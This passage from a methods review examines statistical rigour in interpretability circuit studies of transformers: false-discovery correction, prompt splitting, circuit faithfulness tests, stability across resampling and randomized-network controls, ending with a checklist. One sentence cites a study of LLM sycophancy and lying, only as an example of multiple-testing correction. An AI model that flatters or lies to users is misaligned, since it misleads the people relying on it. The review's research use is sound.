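Ramdas tested this on the leukemia data that Fan and Lv used, running 120 BH analyses at level 0.1. The analyses varied the treatment of weak measurements, the statistical test and the patients included. They selected between 178 and 951 of the 7,129 gene measurements, and every analysis selected the same 66. In a separate group of patients, 51% of the measurements with credit above 0.75 replicated, compared with 5.5% of those with credit of 0.25 or less. For a circuit, the runs could vary the replacement value and the prompt sample, as long as every run tests the same null hypothesis.

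### False discovery control in circuit studies

Several interpretability papers report BH corrections, but often for a few main results rather than for individual components. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of sycophancy and lying, corrects 18 tests that combine six models with three kinds of intervention, and 14 remain significant at 0.05. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) corrects 95 p-values from all its analyses, and 63 remain significant. These corrections support the papers' overall conclusions but don't limit how many individual heads are listed by mistake.

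The correction has little value if it covers only results that already looked good. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies BH at 0.05 to its 30 headline results, and all 30 survive. The paper calls this a "weak sieve". If every p-value on a list is already below 0.05, BH at 0.05 can't remove any of them, because it compares the largest p-value with 0.05 and keeps the whole list if that one passes. The correction has to include every component the researcher tested, even those that go unreported.

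Ahmad and colleagues come closer to this in their study of ablation doses. They chose candidate units from the model's weights before applying any dose, then controlled the FDR at 0.05 across each model's full list, including control units that the core couldn't affect. Of 81 units, 68 passed, and about three of those would be false discoveries on average if the rate holds. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the cut-off, so failing isn't good evidence that those six don't respond. The null hypothesis was a slope of zero, so a unit could contribute to the verdict and still fail if its contribution didn't change with the dose.

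### Selecting and testing on the same prompts

Applying BH to all 144 heads accounts for the search for the best ones, but picking the best heads first and then testing only those on the same prompts does not. Suppose no head has any effect, and each head's average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05. The highest of the 144 averages will typically be about 0.13, with an uncorrected p-value below 0.01, even though that head's expected effect on new prompts is zero. Selected heads that do matter also tend to look stronger than they are, because chance raised some of their averages enough for them to be selected.

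In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) found that selecting and testing heads on the same data can make them look specialized. In 14 models, they located heads that affect moral judgments, such as whether stealing medicine for a dying child is "justified" or "wrong". The heads looked more specific to morality when they were selected and tested on the same pairs of phrases than when they were selected on separate pairs. On newly written pairs that ended in "is morally", the located heads accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral judgments as for judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence (ratio 1.00, 97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07).

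Data splitting avoids the problem by selecting components on one set of prompts and testing them on another. This is harder in medicine, where patients are scarce, but interpretability researchers can often generate more prompts easily. Splitting also makes the correction milder. If the first set reduces 144 heads to 20, the Bonferroni threshold at the 0.05 level rises from 0.00035 to 0.0025. The new prompts should differ in more than the names, since a head that depends on one template will pass again if that template is reused.

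*ObserverBench* (2026) follows this approach. It ranked 784 heads by how much they attended to a target value, ablated the top 32 on one set of prompts, and chose eight, with no more than two from any layer. It then ablated the eight together on 256 separate prompts and compared them with control heads from the same layers, matched on attention and output size but not on their effects. Ablating the selected heads did much more damage. This confirms that the group matters, but it doesn't show that each of the eight is necessary, and the search could not have found a head outside the top 32 for attention.

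Researchers can also split by model. Ha and colleagues developed their selection rule on a 760-million-parameter model, then applied it unchanged to a larger one. Replicating an effect still leaves some doubt about what the heads do. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) concludes that held-out controls can distinguish a replicable effect from arbitrary disruption, but that a head's specificity to one task may still fail to replicate.

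### Searches that adapt as they go

The remove-and-rescore procedure for finding backups makes it harder to count tests, because each round's results determine which components the researcher removes next. If the researcher starts by removing three name movers and removes three more heads after each round, the first three rounds involve 141 + 138 + 135 = 414 conditional tests. At a significance level of 0.05, these tests would produce about 20 false positives if no head mattered.

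*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem. The group, at Google DeepMind, developed DISCO to find patterns in a model's behavior rather than the components responsible for it. A language model proposes hypotheses about a target model's behavior, such as how often it draws orange cats when asked for a cat in a kitchen, and uses the results to decide what to test next. Madras and colleagues found that in existing searches of this kind, between 40% and 95% of the discoveries were false on average.

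Their solution uses e-values, an alternative to p-values in which large numbers are evidence against the null hypothesis. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the money a gambler ends up with after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. One way to convert a p-value *p* to an e-value is *E* = *κp*^(*κ*−1), for a fixed *κ* between 0 and 1. If *κ* is ½, a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5 and a p-value of 1 becomes ½. E-values from successive rounds of new data can be multiplied, so three rounds that each have a p-value of 0.01 give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

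eBH, the e-value version of BH, selects the *k* hypotheses with the largest e-values, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*-th largest e-value is at least *K*/(*αk*). Here *K* is the number of hypotheses and *α* is the target FDR. eBH controls the FDR under any dependence. Madras and colleagues used half of each existing search's budget to propose hypotheses, then the other half to test them on new outputs with eBH. This lowered the FDR to around the target of 0.1, but the searches made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

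Part of that loss occurs because eBH requires a maximum number of hypotheses to be set in advance, and setting it too high makes every test stricter. DISCO uses the number actually tested, but it restricts the search in two ways. It stops testing a hypothesis once the evidence is strong enough or after a fixed number of rounds, and the choice of what to test next can depend on each e-value only through the broad range it falls in. In Madras and colleagues' experiments, DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

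A search for backups in GPT-2 small wouldn't need that refinement, because the number of heads is known. E-values could still be useful if each round used new prompts. Under the null hypothesis that a head has no effect in any context, its e-values from different rounds can be multiplied even though the removed set keeps changing. At level 0.1, selecting 20 of the 144 heads would require each to have an e-value of at least 144/(0.1 × 20) = 72. A head that did nothing in the intact model would start with an e-value of about ½, but this could still rise to 72 after the researcher removed the components it backs up.

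## Testing the selected set as a whole

Suppose a model scores 1 when component X is active along with at least one of two backups, Y and Z, and 0 otherwise. A fourth component, N, has no effect. Ablating one component at a time identifies only X. The selected set contains no false discoveries, but it can't produce the behavior because X alone scores 0.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

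Wang and colleagues judged the IOI circuit as a set by three criteria:

- Faithfulness: after ablating everything outside the circuit, the score should stay close to the full model's.
- Completeness: take any subset *K* of the circuit and ablate it twice, once in the full model and once in the circuit running alone. The two scores should be close for every *K*.
- Minimality: for every component in the circuit, there should be some subset *K* of the other members such that removing the component after *K* changes the circuit's score.

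Each criterion detects a different error in the example:

| Candidate circuit | Score alone | Error | Criterion that detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | Can't produce the behavior | Faithfulness |
| X, Y | 1 | Omits the backup Z | Completeness: without Y, the model scores 1 and the circuit scores 0 |
| X, Y, Z, N | 1 | Includes the irrelevant N | Minimality: removing N never changes the score |
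| X, Y, Z | 1 | None | – |

A test of minimality has to allow other members to be removed before the one being tested. In the last circuit, removing Y alone changes nothing because Z is still there, so removing only one member at a time would make both backups seem superfluous.

Completeness is the hardest to check, because a circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test. Researchers therefore search for subsets whose removal exposes a gap. For example, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and found that adding their CoAx heads roughly halved the gap.

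### The first formal test suite

A faithfulness figure such as the IOI circuit's 87% is hard to judge with nothing to compare it to. In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned the criteria into hypothesis tests, treating a circuit as a set of edges. Their three strictest tests are:

1. Equivalence. On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. The circuit fails if the data show that its chance of winning is outside the range of 40% to 60%.
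2. Independence. With the circuit ablated, the remainder's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score on that prompt.
3. Minimality. Removing any edge from the circuit should change its score more than removing an irrelevant edge would.

The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges, which nobody has in advance. Shi and colleagues create them by "inflating" the circuit with a random path from input to output, which they assume is irrelevant. They then remove one of the added edges and record the change in score. Repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times gives a reference distribution. An edge counts as unnecessary if there is evidence that its effect exceeds fewer than 90% of the reference effects.

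The test runs on every edge, with a Bonferroni correction for the multiple comparisons. A significant result counts against the circuit, so the correction makes the test easier for the circuit to pass.

They applied the tests to two synthetic circuits that Tracr had compiled into a model and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

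| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Prompts on which the circuit beats the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | – |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 10% |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |

The docstring result is unclear because Shi and colleagues count the circuit as minimal in the main text but report in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges stand out from the reference edges. They also removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that mattered least, and could drop about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness.

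Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. The null hypothesis in all three is that the circuit is ideal, so almost any circuit will pass if a study uses too few prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit. Even a remainder that can still do the task would pass the independence test if it scored equally well on every prompt.

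Two more lenient tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits built from paths between input and output, and the circuit fails unless there is significant evidence that it does better. To show that it beats at least 90% of such circuits, at a significance level of 0.05, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model.

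On IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, which looked paradoxical. This happened when the replacement activations came from another prompt, but not when they were zeros.

### When the remainder changes sides

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found the same pattern for whole heads and measured the interaction behind it. They used 1,000 IOI prompts and took replacement outputs from three-name prompts. The last column below is approximate because it subtracts these results from the average logit difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on other prompts.

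| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference | Approximate logit difference left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.6 |
| The 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 | 2.1 |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 | −1.2 |
| All 144 | 3.68 | −0.1 |

If we treat the circuit and the remainder as two large components, their interaction is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.52 using unrounded values. Ablating the 118 heads in the remainder lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so these heads favor the right answer only when the circuit is intact. Ablating everything lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, so the reversal isn't an artifact of averaging.

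A head that copies whichever name it attends to could behave this way. It would copy "Mary" when the S-inhibition heads steer its attention, but without them it might copy "John", which appears twice. Vaidvanathan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the 118 heads may also include some that always help and others that always hurt.

Because of the interaction, the circuit's share of the behavior depends on the test. Ablating the circuit in the intact model removes 4.75, or 129% of what ablating every head removes. Restoring the circuit in a model with every head ablated recovers 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24, or 61%. Reporting only the first figure would make the circuit look more than sufficient to explain the behavior, although ablating the other heads in the intact model causes a drop of 1.44.

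It also weakens comparisons with random sets. A large random set may include the whole circuit plus many heads that push toward "John" once the circuit is gone, so removing it can do less damage than removing the circuit alone. A circuit whose removal does more damage than removing larger random sets is therefore only weak evidence that the circuit contains everything important. Reporting all four rows of the table avoids both problems and takes only four runs per prompt once the replacement outputs are saved.

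### How much circuits vary

These tests take the circuit as given. Later work has also asked whether the same search would find it again.

In 2026, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of edges in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. When they estimated the scores with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

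They then bootstrapped 100 new datasets by sampling from the original prompts with replacement, and repeated a gradient-based search on each. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in either circuit. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges.

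The average was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799). These higher averages are hard to explain by sampling error alone, because new data should vary at least as much as resampled data of the same size.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two Greater-Than circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 when the searches that found them differed in how they averaged scores and replaced activations. Two IOI circuits found with different gradient methods had an overlap of 0.071.

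These circuits were so small that one more or one fewer shared edge would change the index noticeably. The Greater-Than circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three, while the IOI circuits had nine and six and shared one. The Greater-Than case is more informative because both circuits gave the same answer as the model on about 80% of prompts. The two IOI circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about how many good circuits exist.

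Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They distinguish instability, which more data might reduce, from non-identifiability, where several circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data. In the toy model, {X, Y} and {X, Z} have a Jaccard index of one third, but both are faithful, and testing more prompts would not give a reason to choose one over the other.

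### Different circuits that work alike

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) suggests that much of this variation may not matter. It uses ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token that followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. It varies how common the tokens are in the training data and repeats each extraction three times with new prompts.

For tokens of similar frequency, the average Jaccard index between repeated extractions fell from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest, and was below the 0.8 guideline in every model. But a circuit's accuracy on prompts from another extraction was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on prompts from its own extraction. Edges that ACDC selected for only one frequency range improved accuracy on other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on the range they were selected for.

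Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two circuits compute the answer in the same way. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. These circuits were each right 88% to 96% of the time, so they would agree about that often even if their errors were independent. There is stronger evidence that the circuits share a mechanism. Internal representations could be swapped between frequency ranges, and the tests detected a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate mechanisms.

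The circuits also had a stable core. In the four larger models, edges that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of prompt recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. Requiring an edge to appear for all five was too strict, and in the largest model those edges recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy.

The way researchers run a circuit can hide such gaps. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those the search excluded. Keeping these extra connections raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five kinds of prompt by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A claim about specific edges therefore needs a test that keeps only those edges.

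A low Jaccard index between circuits is therefore a reason to compare how they behave on each other's prompts before concluding that they are different mechanisms. Circuits that behave similarly can still be incomplete, as {X, Y} and {X, Z} show.

### Stability selection

Statisticians have a standard way to deal with selections that change from sample to sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run a selection method on many random halves of the data and keep the variables that it chooses in at least a share *π* of them. If the method chooses *q* of *p* variables on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

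*q*² / ((2*π* − 1)*p*).

For example, if each run of a search selects 200 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and the researcher keeps those that appear in at least 90% of runs, the bound is about 1.5 false edges.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 4,088 bacterial genes after scrambling the data for all but six. Only three of the six stood out from the scrambled genes with the lasso, compared with at least four with stability selection. All six stood out when they also varied the lasso's penalties at random.

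The bound assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that every irrelevant variable is equally likely to be selected. The second assumption is implausible for a network, where an irrelevant edge into a name mover head may score quite differently from one in the first layer.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, remove both assumptions, but they limit how many variables with a low chance of selection end up on the final list, whether or not they are relevant. If a search picks 50 of 1,000 variables, the average chance of selection is 5%. With a cut-off of 60%, voting then keeps on average at most a quarter as many of the variables below that 5% as a single run on half the data would. They argue that voting can only be expected to favor the variables the original method tends to select.

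Voting therefore can't recover a backup that the method misses every time. In the toy model, single ablation would select X in every run and never select Y or Z. Greedy pruning, by contrast, would keep X every time and, if it tests the components in random order, keep Y in about half the runs and Z in the other half. Each run finds a faithful circuit, but a 60% cut-off would discard both backups and leave only X, which scores 0.

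A search that selects too few components has a similar effect. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises selecting enough variables in each run to include every relevant one.

### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use voting to guarantee that small changes to the prompts won't change a circuit:

1. Delete each prompt at random with probability *p*.
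2. Run any circuit-finding method on the remaining prompts.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Certify a component as "in" if more than a share *τ* of the circuits include it, and as "out" if more than *τ* exclude it. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out.

The guarantee covers up to *r* added, deleted or replaced prompts, where *r* is log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down. A random deletion removes all *r* changed prompts with probability *p*^*r*, and the search then runs on the same data as before. The changes can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − *p*^*r*, so a share above *τ* stays above one half.

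With *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, the settings for image classifiers, *r* is 1. Raising *r* to 59 would mean deleting 99% of the prompts each time, leaving the search with very little data.

The formula guarantees only a majority, although Anani and colleagues describe the certified decision as unchanged. Suppose a search drops a component whenever one unusual prompt is present. Adding that prompt would lower the component's share from 100% to 60%, which is still a majority but too low to certify the component again at 95%.

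On GPT-2 small, the certified IOI circuit had 12.9% of the model's edges and the ordinary one had 30%. Both were 100% accurate. For Greater-Than, the certified circuit had 1% of the edges and the ordinary one had 4%. Voting can therefore remove many edges without hurting performance on the task.

The results for image classifiers are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate and the full model 7%. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. A circuit that is so much more accurate than the model also isn't faithful in the sense used here.

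The certificate concerns the search method's consistency, so a dormant backup that scores zero on every sample would be certified as "out" with the highest possible confidence. To find stable backups, a researcher could ablate the known circuit first and then run the vote on the remaining components.

### Random sets and randomized networks

A circuit should do better than a random set of the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, every circuit outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of edges, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. However, those edges didn't have to connect, so many of the random sets may have had no complete path from input to output. Shi and colleagues compared against connected paths, which are harder to beat.

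Comparing a set with random sets of the same size shows whether it is unusually important, but not whether its importance is specific to the behavior. Testing for specificity requires random sets that also damage the task about as much when ablated. Gong and colleagues used such sets to show that the IOI backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. For a whole circuit, a researcher can compare how much ablating the circuit and ablating the matched sets damage other tasks. If the circuit's ablation harms those tasks as much as the matched sets' does, the circuit may contain generally important components.

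A further control is to run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of locations tested.

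They found a similar result in a language model with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than expected. They recommend repeating an analysis on copies of the network with randomized weights and reporting only effects larger than those found in the copies. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

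A random network usually can't do the task, so its logit difference is close to zero, and expressing a circuit's effect as a percentage of that difference is meaningless. It is better to compare raw effects, or how well a circuit reproduces the random network's own outputs. The whole search should run again on each random network, because testing only the original circuit wouldn't show how easily the search finds a circuit there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call this control a very low bar, since passing it shows only that the result depends on training.

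### A checklist for published claims

Few papers will meet every condition below. The right-hand column gives the doubt that remains when a paper doesn't meet one.

| What to look for | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| The paper says whether the circuit is sufficient, necessary or complete, and tests that property | Assume only the property that the experiments tested |
| It states the output measure, the corrupted prompts and the direction of patching, and tries more than one replacement value | The circuit may be specific to one setup |
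| It reports how many components it tested, corrects for all of them and sets a minimum effect in advance | Some members may be chance findings or trivial |
| It gives the sign of each effect | The set may mix promoters with suppressors |
| It tests the circuit on new prompts with different templates | The effects may be inflated or depend on wording |
| It reports scores for the full model, the circuit alone, the remainder alone and everything ablated | An interaction may make the circuit look more or less important than it is |
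| It ablates the circuit and rescores the remainder, including groups of low scorers | The circuit may omit backups, so disabling it may not disable the behavior |
| It checks for superfluous members, including after removing other members | The circuit may be larger than necessary |
| If it names specific edges, it runs the circuit with only those edges | The evidence supports a claim about components, not connections |
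| It repeats the search on resampled prompts and with other settings, and compares both membership and behavior | The circuit may be one of several that work equally well |
| It compares the circuit with connected random sets matched in size, and with sets matched in damage | Any large or generally important set might do as well |
| If it relies on probes or correlations, it repeats the analysis on randomized networks | The method might find similar patterns in an untrained model |
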